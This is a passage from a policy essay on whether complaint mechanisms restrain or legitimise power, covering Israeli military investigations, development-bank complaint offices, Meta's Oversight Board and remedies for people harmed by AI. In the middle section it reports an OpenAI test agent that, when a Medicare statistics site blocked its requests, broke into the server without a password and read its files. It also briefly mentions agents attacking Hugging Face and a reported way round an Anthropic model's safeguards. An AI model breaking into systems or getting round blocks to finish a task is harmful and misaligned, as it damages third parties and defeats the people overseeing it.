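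B'Tselem concluded that its cooperation had been "lending legitimacy to the occupation regime". Officials cited the investigations to rebut critics at home and abroad, and the group's complaints helped the system appear to work. B'Tselem acknowledged that Palestinian victims had nowhere else to complain. *How Israeli Military's Justice System Shields Illegal Occupation*, an article B'Tselem wrote for its funder, Open Society Foundations, argued that withdrawal would at least spare families false hope.

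The army called the report "tendentious", according to Yonah Jeremy Bob's *‘There is no longer any point in pursuing justice,’ group says*. It said that official commissions had found its investigations consistent with international law, and that the attorney general and the Supreme Court supervised and had long endorsed its decisions. The state also said that reforms after two of those commissions had made investigations deeper and faster.

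The supervision was real. The Supreme Court once made military prosecutors bring heavier charges against a battalion commander who had ordered a soldier to shoot a handcuffed prisoner in the foot. But the state acknowledged in its own submissions that the court dismissed most such petitions. In its statement, the army described who supervised the system but did not dispute B'Tselem's main point, that the system seldom led to charges.

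### The groups that went on filing

Two other Israeli groups, Yesh Din and Adalah, agreed with nearly all of B'Tselem's criticisms but kept filing complaints. +972 Magazine's *Leading Israeli rights group to stop cooperating with the IDF* reported that both felt obliged to seek legal redress for the victims they represented. Adalah's lawyer, Nadeem Shehadeh, added that complaints exhausted the remedies available in Israel and created a formal record. Al-Haq, a Palestinian group that had stopped cooperating with the army long before, welcomed B'Tselem's decision.

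The record matters because the International Criminal Court can prosecute only when a state is unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate. According to Yesh Din's *Law Enforcement on Israeli Soldiers Suspected of Harming Palestinians and Their Property* (2024), Israel rejects the court's jurisdiction partly by arguing that it already investigates allegations against its forces. Each complaint gives Israel another investigation to cite, but a long series of abandoned investigations is also evidence that the system is not genuine. Al-Haq's director thought B'Tselem's withdrawal would also help show this, but B'Tselem said it was not trying to move cases to the court.

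The army still received complaints after the withdrawal. Between 2018 and 2022 it recorded 862 about soldiers in the West Bank, only 12 per cent of them from human rights organisations. More came from the army's own units and from a Justice Ministry office that reviews complaints against the security service. By October 2024, prosecutors had brought charges in 13 of those cases. The Times of Israel's *Less than 1% of complaints against soldiers in West Bank* (2026) gives army figures for 2016 to 2024, when 2,427 complaints led to 552 investigations and 23 indictments.

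These rates are lower than the 3 per cent in B'Tselem's table, but the comparison is rough because B'Tselem selected its cases and some recent ones may still be open. The figures give no sign that either approach made prosecutions more common, but they do undermine the idea that complaint systems work by persuading victims. In 2022 a man told Yesh Din that soldiers had knocked him down and cracked his shin at a checkpoint. He did not complain because he expected no punishment. He said that if he had known the soldier would be punished, he would have complained even if it meant being barred from Israel for years. If the system lends the army legitimacy, it does so mainly among Israelis, foreign governments and courts.

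### Park's account of American pressure

Susan Park takes a more favourable view of complaint mechanisms. In *The Good Hegemon* (2022), she argues that the United States made the development banks accept complaints offices and then kept pressing for improvements. Bank managers mostly resisted, which they would have had little reason to do if the offices had been created only to make the banks look good.

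Park finds that American motives were mixed. The United States had long used audits and evaluations to keep control of banks in which it was a leading shareholder. In the 1990s activists showed that projects were harming the people they were supposed to help, and American officials adapted the same tools to give those people a way to complain. They could press the banks by tying new contributions to reform, using their large share of the votes, and lobbying other governments. Park credits activists with demanding accountability but thinks they would have failed without the United States. As evidence, she notes that the United States later sought complaints offices at the other banks even when activists and other governments showed little interest.

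Most of the banks bargained for a bigger role for management in investigations than the World Bank had been able to get. Managers most often resorted to avoidance, for instance by making offices hard to reach, giving investigators "ceremonial information", or failing to act on findings. Some denied that complaints were legitimate. In the worst cases, staff withheld evidence or tried to talk people out of complaining.

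The offices nonetheless improved, partly because the United States insisted on reviews every two or three years. According to Park (2019), the Asian Development Bank replaced its first complaints office in 2003 after that office had handled claims badly, and the new one later mediated a dispute in Kazakhstan over a road that threatened farmers' access to grazing land. By Park's count, the offices of five development banks and the World Bank's private-sector arms had received 821 claims by the end of 2016. They had investigated 118 of these for compliance, and in 56 they found that the bank had broken its policies, which led to monitoring.

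Park concludes that the banks now accept a duty to correct harm but do little more to prevent it, because their staff are still rewarded mainly for lending. ANU's summary of her research, *The Good Hegemon*, adds that the United States judges the offices by "proxy indicators of effectiveness", such as reports and oversight procedures, and by campaign groups' scrutiny. This is a serious weakness, since managers can probably satisfy proxy indicators with ceremonial information.

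Park's evidence on the origins of the offices is strong, but it does not show that a dominant state will accept restraint of its own conduct. American officials imposed scrutiny on institutions they helped to govern. They may also have liked having an independent source of information about managers they wanted to control, so the two motives Park describes are hard to separate.

### Critics who value the legitimacy

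In a joint statement against the merger plan in May 2026, Urgewald, Accountability Counsel and three other campaign groups argued that the World Bank's complaints offices were worth protecting because of the legitimacy they brought. The Inspection Panel and CAO, they wrote, had given the Bank "a credible claim to accountability and legitimacy", which was "not a minor asset". They said it helped shareholders justify funding the Bank and answer people who asked why it was immune from lawsuits.

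B'Tselem could have cited the same facts as reasons to withdraw. The five groups conceded part of the critics' case when they wrote that the offices were why deeply sceptical organisations had worked with the Bank instead of writing it off. The two sides differ about what the public gets in return for this cooperation. The groups believed that the offices had documented harm and forced the Bank to respond, while B'Tselem thought that soldiers and their commanders had almost nothing to fear.

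The groups were writing to shareholders, so they had reason to stress what the Bank stood to lose. Their warning was also a threat, because campaigners can stop vouching for an office. They wanted a year's delay before any decision on the Panel, but the boards approved the merger soon afterwards. Losing the approval of campaign groups was evidently not enough to stop the boards, whereas in 1993 the US Congress could withhold money.

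### Four tests

To distinguish restraint from legitimation, it can help to examine whether the institution reverses decisions, bears costs, changes its rules or tries to weaken the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Decisions reversed | Costs to the institution | Rules changed | Efforts to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions Ombudsperson | 72 petitions granted by March 2025 | Governments lose sanctions they imposed, but pay no compensation | Stronger delisting procedure in 2011 | Insecure contracts, though no known pressure on recommendations |
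| World Bank Inspection Panel | Few | An emergency programme in Uganda | Several, including guidance on outside workers | The Board refused or narrowed investigations in the 1990s |
| CAO | None at Mundra | A promise to fund support for abused pupils in Kenya | New policy on leaving projects | The board rejected its findings on Cambodia |
| Israeli military investigations | 23 indictments from 2,427 complaints | Fall mainly on junior soldiers | New policy on killings in 2011 | Lawmakers tried to block prosecutions |

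Reversed decisions are the most direct evidence that a complaint mechanism restrains power, but their importance matters as much as their number. An army can charge a private for disobeying orders without reconsidering the orders themselves. Delisting substantially restrains the sanctions committee's power over the Ombudsperson's petitioners, but the committee still decides whom to add to the list. A low number of reversals may also mean that the institution fears complaints and makes fewer decisions that need reversing.

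Consequences that an institution bears itself are harder to fake than procedures. The UN passed the cost of its Haiti programme to voluntary donors. In the Israeli system, an indictment mostly affects one soldier. Only two of the 195 investigations into killings that the army opened between 2016 and 2024 led to charges. One led to charges against Elor Azaria, who was filmed shooting dead a wounded and disarmed attacker. B'Tselem gives Palestinians video cameras and planned to continue after 2016. Such footage probably puts more pressure on prosecutors than most written complaints do.

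A changed rule is the weakest of the four tests because it is the easiest thing for an institution to offer. In 2003 B'Tselem and another group asked the Supreme Court to overturn the army's policy of not automatically investigating killings. In April 2011, while the case was pending, the army said it would generally investigate each killing at once unless it happened in combat. The army attributed the change to calmer conditions, though the lawsuit may have helped.

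That July, Ibrahim Sarhan became the first person soldiers killed in the West Bank under the new policy. Senior officers stopped investigators from questioning the soldiers for seven days, until their unit had finished its own inquiry, and the army closed the case for lack of evidence. Between 2018 and 2022 the army opened investigations into 107 of the 219 killings reported to it. Yesh Din blames this on a very broad interpretation of "actual combat". A rule like this should count as a restraint on power only if later cases turn out differently.

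Attempts to weaken a mechanism suggest that someone fears it. Park's account of resistance inside the banks is one example. In July 2024 Israeli military police arrested nine soldiers at the Sde Teiman base on suspicion of severely abusing a Palestinian detainee. Other soldiers barricaded themselves in the base, and protesters, including members of parliament, forced their way through its fence, according to *Israeli Lawmakers Try to Block Torture Prosecutions*. The Israel Democracy Institute recounts that the army's chief lawyer later resigned during an investigation into the leak of a video that allegedly showed the abuse. In March 2026 military prosecutors dropped the charges against five soldiers, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu welcomed the decision, according to Amnesty International's *Decision to drop charges against soldiers accused of abuse of Palestinian detainees* (2026).

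This case is hard to explain if the army's investigations are purely for show, because people would have had no reason to storm a base to stop one. But the soldiers escaped trial, so resistance is evidence only that a mechanism could restrain power. A lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because an institution may leave a complaints office alone either out of respect or because the office has never constrained it.

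### How far the two go together

A complaint mechanism can both restrain an institution and legitimise its power. If it does restrain the institution, it should make that power look more justified, because the power is then better justified. Legitimation becomes objectionable when the institution gets more credit than its conduct deserves. The UN sanctions system earned some of its credit by removing people from its sanctions lists. The Israeli army claims similar credit for a system in which about one complaint in a hundred leads to charges against soldiers.

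An institution's need to appear lawful can also help its critics. When it promises to follow rules, outsiders can judge it by those rules, and it may have to make concessions to keep the promise believable. The sociologist Lisa Hajjar, quoted in the OpenGlobalRights essay, writes that the "ornate legalism of official discourse" helped create Israel's human rights movement.

How much an institution concedes depends on whether the people whose approval it needs can check results and are willing to act on what they find. The European judges who ruled for Kadi in 2013 examined the evidence and did not treat the Ombudsperson's existence as enough. American officials who rely on proxy indicators are easier to satisfy, and a board that can ignore its critics has little to lose by disappointing them.

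Campaigners can improve these checks both by filing complaints and by refusing to. B'Tselem could publish its 739 outcomes only because it had filed complaints for years, and its withdrawal drew attention to them. If every group had withdrawn in 2016, there would be fewer files from which to judge the army today. But officials could still have cited B'Tselem's cooperation if it had stayed. A group deciding whether to stay therefore has to consider what other groups are doing and whether the people it represents would lose a real chance of redress. Most Palestinians already had very little chance of it.

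## Complaint channels for people harmed by AI systems

People harmed by an AI system from another country have no single place to complain. Their options depend on where they live, what kind of harm they suffered and whether they hold an account with the company that built the system. They also have to know that the system harmed them. Even a wealthy government can fail to notice such harm, as Australia discovered in 2026.

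### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased agent, an AI model that can use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task by itself. The agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The site blocked some of its requests, so the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

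The OpenAI agent read parts of the Medicare portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, according to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to the company, the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that the portal is separate from the systems that hold individual claims.

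OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It did not tell Australia until 10 September, when its security team emailed the public tip-off inbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Earlier that month, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). Services Australia staff found the email a day and a half after it arrived and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public five days later.

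Few individuals had grounds to complain, because the agent apparently took no personal information. If it had copied patients' records, the patients could have complained to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which can act against foreign companies that do business in Australia. But they would first have had to learn of the copying. Australian law requires organisations to tell people about serious leaks of their data, but Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepts in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the agency might never have discovered it without the company's email.

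A criminal case was another possibility. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports others making the same argument. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on HeadTopics, a partly machine-edited news digest that is not a strong source. If this account is right, the government's own agencies could have made a formal report to police but did not.

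On 6 October Kwon opened his appearance before a parliamentary committee in Sydney with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it would now notify people even when it had only partial information. It had recently told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

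Australia could put pressure on OpenAI in ways most victims cannot. The company was a partner in a planned data centre that needed government clearance, and it wanted looser copyright rules for training its models. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and most of those organisations could not have brought one of its executives to a hearing.

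In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, though it did not publish the review. Ministers announced a new regulator that could penalise developers for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the review had asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. The review had also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm, but the government has not yet decided whether to create one.

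These plans mostly concern developers' duties to the government. They would make a patient more likely to learn that an AI agent had copied her records, but nothing ministers announced would give her a new claim for compensation.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further in letting individuals complain. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and applies to foreign companies that put them on the European market. Since 2 August 2026, Article 85 has allowed anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, a national office that checks whether products on sale are legal. This right belongs to "any natural or legal person", so the complainant need not be European or live in Europe.

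However, the article only requires the authority to take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The authority does not have to tell the complainant what it found, and it cannot award her compensation. The EU's data protection law is stronger on keeping complainants informed, since it lets them sue the authority if they hear nothing from it for three months.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. If a decision significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation, not the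 company that built it.

Article 86 has also applied since August 2026, but its practical value is doubtful for now. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties on high-risk systems, in stages, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, a company could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk yet.

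Foreigners outside the EU probably cannot use the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. Suppose a hospital in Munich uses software to screen job applications, and the software rejects a nurse in Manila. The Act applies to affected people who are "located in the Union", so she would seem to have no right to an explanation, although a Filipino nurse already living in Munich would.

Data protection law may help the nurse more, because it protects anyone whose data an organisation in the EU processes, wherever that person lives. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone. The European Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people must get an intelligible account of how the system used their data. The nurse can complain to a German data protection authority and sue the hospital for compensation. But if a recruiter made the decision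 and only glanced at the software's score, she may not have a right to that information.

The right to complain is narrower for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies, called "downstream providers", build into their own systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models' developers, and Article 89 lets only downstream providers complain to the office. The complaint must set out the facts and the rules that the developer has allegedly broken. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

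This leaves out most of the people a model might harm. A downstream company usually knows more about the model than its customers do, so its complaints may be better informed, but it may depend on the developer and hesitate to accuse it. People whom the model harms directly have to persuade a company, a national authority or the office to act.

People harmed by AI systems can seek compensation in court. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue its importer or representative. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

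But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help a person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system, or a government whose server an AI agent had searched. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

### Treaties and reporting laws

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI and human rights. Governments outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Each party must ensure that people can get an effective remedy when an AI system violates their human rights. Those people should receive enough information to contest decisions made with the system and be able to complain to an authority.

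The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. Countries that join must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies working for them, but may choose other measures for the rest of the private sector. They need not apply it to national security. The convention creates no international body to hear individual complaints, so people have to rely on whatever their own country or the offending country provides. A person in a country that has not joined would have to complain in one that has.

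American states have concentrated on making developers report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report such incidents, and the law does not require them to live in California. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and likewise gives injured people no right to sue.

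California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mostly covering events that kill or injure people or sharply raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach under this law, and the law would not have required the company to tell Australia.

A foreigner can still bring an ordinary lawsuit against an American developer in an American court. Private companies don't have the immunity that protected the UN in the Haiti cases. But an American judge can dismiss the case in favor of a court in the country where the harm occurred, as happened to the Ecuadorians who sued Texaco in New York. The foreigner might then win at home but struggle to collect from a company with no property there.

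### Appeals to the developers

People can also complain to the company that built the system. The leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let users appeal account suspensions. Appeals are free, and users in many countries can file them without a lawyer. However, the company decides appeals against its own decisions, which the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights warn against.

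These appeals are also limited to correcting mistakes about what a user did. Users cannot use them to challenge a company's policy, such as a decision not to offer its services in their country. People who never opened an account have nothing to appeal. The staff of Services Australia were in that position, as is anyone defamed in a chatbot's answer.

In 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of a small district near Melbourne, learned that ChatGPT was generating false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact reported the bribery scheme to the authorities. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI threatening to sue for defamation, but he never took the case to trial. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT cut off its replies before producing his name. This presumably stopped the false story, but it also blocked accurate information about him. OpenAI controlled both the system and the remedy,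 so it could choose whichever fix was cheapest for it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board, which began taking cases in October 2020, is the fullest attempt by a technology company to submit to outside judgment. Its members include former judges, journalists, academics and a former prime minister of Denmark, Helle Thorning-Schmidt. Users anywhere in the world can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's own process, to have their own post restored or someone else's removed.

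Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a single post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta has promised to answer them publicly, normally within 60 days.

Meta had left up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, because it considered the video newsworthy. In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board overturned that decision and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. Cambodia's government banned the Board's members from the country. The Board could therefore get one post removed, but Meta still decided whether to suspend the accounts, which mattered more to Cambodians.

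The caseload limits the Board even more. It received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and published 12 full decisions. It has since added quicker procedures for some cases, but it still cannot offer most people a hearing. It selects cases that raise important questions and hopes that its reasoning will improve how Meta treats everyone else.

In one case, a user in India reported an AI-generated nude picture resembling an Indian public figure. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically, and the user's appeal closed the same way. Meta removed the picture only after its Oversight Board chose the case. In July 2024 the Board ruled that the company should have taken it down in the first place. The outcome was right, but it depended on the Board choosing this appeal from hundreds of thousands.

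Meta funds the Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money it has given, so it cannot punish the Board for a ruling by immediately cutting off its funds. But the Board will eventually need Meta to renew its support. Few of the other complaints offices have as much protection from the institution they judge.

Meta can also bypass the Board, as it did in January 2025 when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the Board criticised Meta for making these changes hastily and asked it to assess their effects on human rights, but the Board could not reverse them. Early in 2026 the Board took its first case about a permanently disabled account, the kind of dispute that AI developers also have with their users.

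An AI developer could fairly easily copy the Board to handle complaints about suspended accounts and about harmful images or false statements about particular people, because restoring an account or blocking an image costs the company little. The Board would be a poor model for complaints about an AI agent that breaks into a computer system. There is no decision to reverse, and the victim needs an investigation, repairs and perhaps compensation, which the Board has no power to award.

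### Proposals for frontier AI

Most of the better-known proposals for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) deal with reporting or liability. Few would let a foreigner bring her own claim.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to make it easier to report flaws in AI models to their developers: standard forms, company programmes that promise not to sue people who report in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it concerns. The paper borrows this approach from computer security, where such programmes are common. Services Australia's public inbox was one of them. People anywhere in the world could report a flaw, but doing so would not entitle them to a remedy from the developer.

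Lawyers have concentrated on making developers pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be liable for harm from dangerous models even if they took care. He would also let courts add punitive damages when a small incident could easily have been a disaster. His proposal fits the Medicare breach, which Albanese said had minor direct implications, though he warned that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. Ordinary damages for a test file on an old server would be trivial, but under Weil's rule the company would also pay for the risk it had taken.

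*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes applying rules like those for nuclear power to AI developers whose models cause or nearly cause catastrophes. Nuclear plant operators are liable for accidents without proof of fault, up to a limit, and must carry insurance. The advantage of Trout's plan is that the money would exist before the accident, which it did not in Haiti. But the plan covers only catastrophes and near-catastrophes, so it would not help a rejected job applicant.

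The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability forbids courts to discriminate between victims by nationality, domicile or residence, and an AI treaty could copy that rule. It could also set up a claims fund like the one for oil spills from tankers. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for that fund, and victims in any member country can apply to it. But oil spills are visible and their damage can be measured, while people harmed by an AI system may not be able to prove which model harmed them, or that one did.

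In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people harmed by a defective AI system sue its developer under federal product-liability law, and would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the country to accept lawsuits on their behalf. The bill has no matching provision to help people abroad sue American companies.

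In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel, which reports on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss how to govern it. Neither hears complaints. In September 2026 Australia and more than 20 other countries backed a call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister for control of frontier models, but governments would have to agree on what control means before anyone could complain of a breach.

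| Proposal | Design | Power over the developer | Standing for foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Standard flaw reports and a centre to share them | None | Anyone can report, without a right to a remedy |
| Weil | Liability without fault, and extra damages for near-disasters | Court judgments | Only if a court accepts the case |
| Trout | Capped liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophes | Court judgments and insurers' conditions | Depends on the law that adopts it |
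| AI LEAD Act | A federal product-liability claim | Court judgments | No provision for victims abroad |
| Australia's rapid review | Faster incident reports and a possible new offence | Penalties, and perhaps prosecution | None; the state enforces the rules |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific reports and talks between governments | None | None |

Only the liability proposals would give an injured person power over a developer, but they rely on courts that may turn foreigners away. Anyone in the world can complain to a National Contact Point under the OECD's voluntary guidance on responsible AI, but the developer can refuse to take part. To close this gap, a government could let foreigners sue its own developers for harm abroad and forbid judges to send the cases to the claimants' home courts. This would expose its companies to claims that their foreign competitors might not face, so it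 would probably want other governments to do the same.

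## Could a complaint mechanism check a dominant AI power?

No state, company or coalition is yet so far ahead in AI that outsiders must rely on its systems and cannot overrule its decisions. But a US order in 2026 suggests what such a decision might look like. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond, and found it so hard to separate foreigners from Americans that it switched both models off for everyone, according to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (2026).

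The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June after regular talks with Anthropic. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The order did little damage because Fable had been available for only a few days and foreign users had other models. It would have done far more if hospitals and banks abroad had depended on the restricted models.

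### Published views on dominance and shared control

Researchers disagree about how a country or company might become dominant. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the most extreme route. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Whoever builds AGI first decides what instructions it follows. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough, its builder might soon be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own AGI, and so become a world government in practice. The authors call this speculative and think it depends on how fast AI improves and whether the builder still needs outside suppliers.

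Sytsma (2026) models a slower route to dominance in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. A country with better AI uses it more widely, learns from that use and spends the gains on more computing power, and so pulls further ahead. He ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, rivals copied the technology and caught up, while in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. His model assumes that AGI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, so it shows that dominance is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

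Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most concrete plan for sharing control. The plan borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes in an AGI project and could take most decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Countries outside the project would receive some of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. To qualify, they would have to give up training the most advanced models and refrain from attacking members.

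Under the draft treaty, the members would decide whether an outside country still qualified, and a country that failed would lose all AI-related trade. The treaty has no body to hear an appeal from that country or a complaint from one of its citizens. *AGI and World Government* recommends "credible reassurances" for outside countries, partly because frightened governments might steal models or attack data centres, but it also doesn't propose anyone to judge whether the project has kept its word.

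Other proposals deal with power inside the leading country. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group could seize power even in a democracy if AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials whose support it would otherwise need. They recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems, wider access to the best models, and buying critical systems from several suppliers. These measures would protect foreigners indirectly, but none is a complaints channel. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* would let people around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Foreign shareholders would profit from AGI and might gain some influence, but people harmed by it might not own any shares.

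The United States chose self-regulation in September 2026, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promise to remedy any "issues" the checks find, which could mean repairing a fault in a model without compensating anyone. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to a positive future for "the American people and the world", but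 none of the four checks lets a foreigner complain.

### Three decisions and their nearest precedents

A dominant power could harm foreigners in very different ways, so a single complaints office would probably not suit all of them.

| Decision | Nearest precedent | Question for the reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power stops a country's hospitals from using its AI | Compliance review at the World Bank Group | Did the power follow its own published rules? | Restored service, or time to switch to another |
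| One of its AI agents damages a water company's computers abroad | The claims commission the UN promised Haiti | Did this agent cause the loss, and how large was it? | Money |
| Its AI screening system marks a traveller as a threat | The UN sanctions Ombudsperson | Is there enough credible information to justify the mark today? | Removal of the mark |

A reviewer of the hospital decision would need published rules to apply, and in June there were hardly any. The order's legal basis was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, and Axios called the American approach an ad hoc licensing regime. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a "statutory process" that was transparent, fair and clear, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a process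 would help the developer, but hospitals abroad would need their own right to use it. The rules could require notice, reasons and an exception for medical care. If they let the power refuse anyone it chose, a reviewer would have to approve the refusal. Hospitals might instead write an arbitration clause into their contracts, but the company could reply that a government order left it no choice.

A claims commission for damage by AI agents could avoid arguments about fault. The water company would have to prove only that the agent caused its loss. The UN never set up Haiti's commission, so one for AI damage should be set up and funded before anyone needs it. Any deadline for claims should run from the day the victim learns of the damage, because OpenAI did not tell Australia about its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal until 12 weeks after it happened. A commission would work best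 for commercial agents, because a government would probably deny that an agent sent by its military or an intelligence agency was its own.

The screening case looks most like an existing channel, but differs in who can override the reviewer. At the UN, the Ombudsperson's advice to delist takes effect unless governments act to stop it. A single dominant government could block such advice with a signature. The rule might still deter that government from doing so if its head had to sign each rejection, publish reasons and renew the decision every year. In a coalition, the rule could work more like the UN's, with a mark lapsing unless every member voted to keep it.

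### Outside pressure on a dominant power

A dominant power might not face the outside pressure that shaped several of the earlier complaint channels. Foreign courts would keep some influence over it only where it relied on foreigners to carry out its decisions. European judges could forbid European airlines or banks to act on an AI system's threat marks, much as they did with the UN's sanctions. But they could not reach a system that the power used only at its own border, and their country might lose access to AI services in retaliation. In early July, when the European Commission was seeking access to Mythos, its spokesman said European law was "not up for negotiation", according to Ya Libnan. The Commission would find it harder to say that to a power whose models ran Europe's hospitals.

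The dominant country's own parliament and courts would be better placed to check it, because their authority does not depend on how strong other countries are. The US Congress, for example, withheld money to get the World Bank's Inspection Panel created. But legislators answer to their own voters and may not do much for foreigners. They could also lose their power in the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

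Trading partners can withhold supplies, workers and markets. TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands are currently irreplaceable in making advanced chips. Governments could threaten to stop supplying the United States, sell to China instead, or ban American AI from their markets. The Forethought plan lists these threats and notes that many look unlikely now, though governments that feared losing all power might behave differently.

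How long this leverage would last is uncertain. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could cut off trade, accept a short-term loss and eventually outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. If its share grew as Britain's did during the industrial revolution, it would reach about 70 per cent. But American companies would want to sell AI to foreign factories, and those factories would learn to make the new machines. The author thinks one country could probably prevent this only through a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any government would make one.

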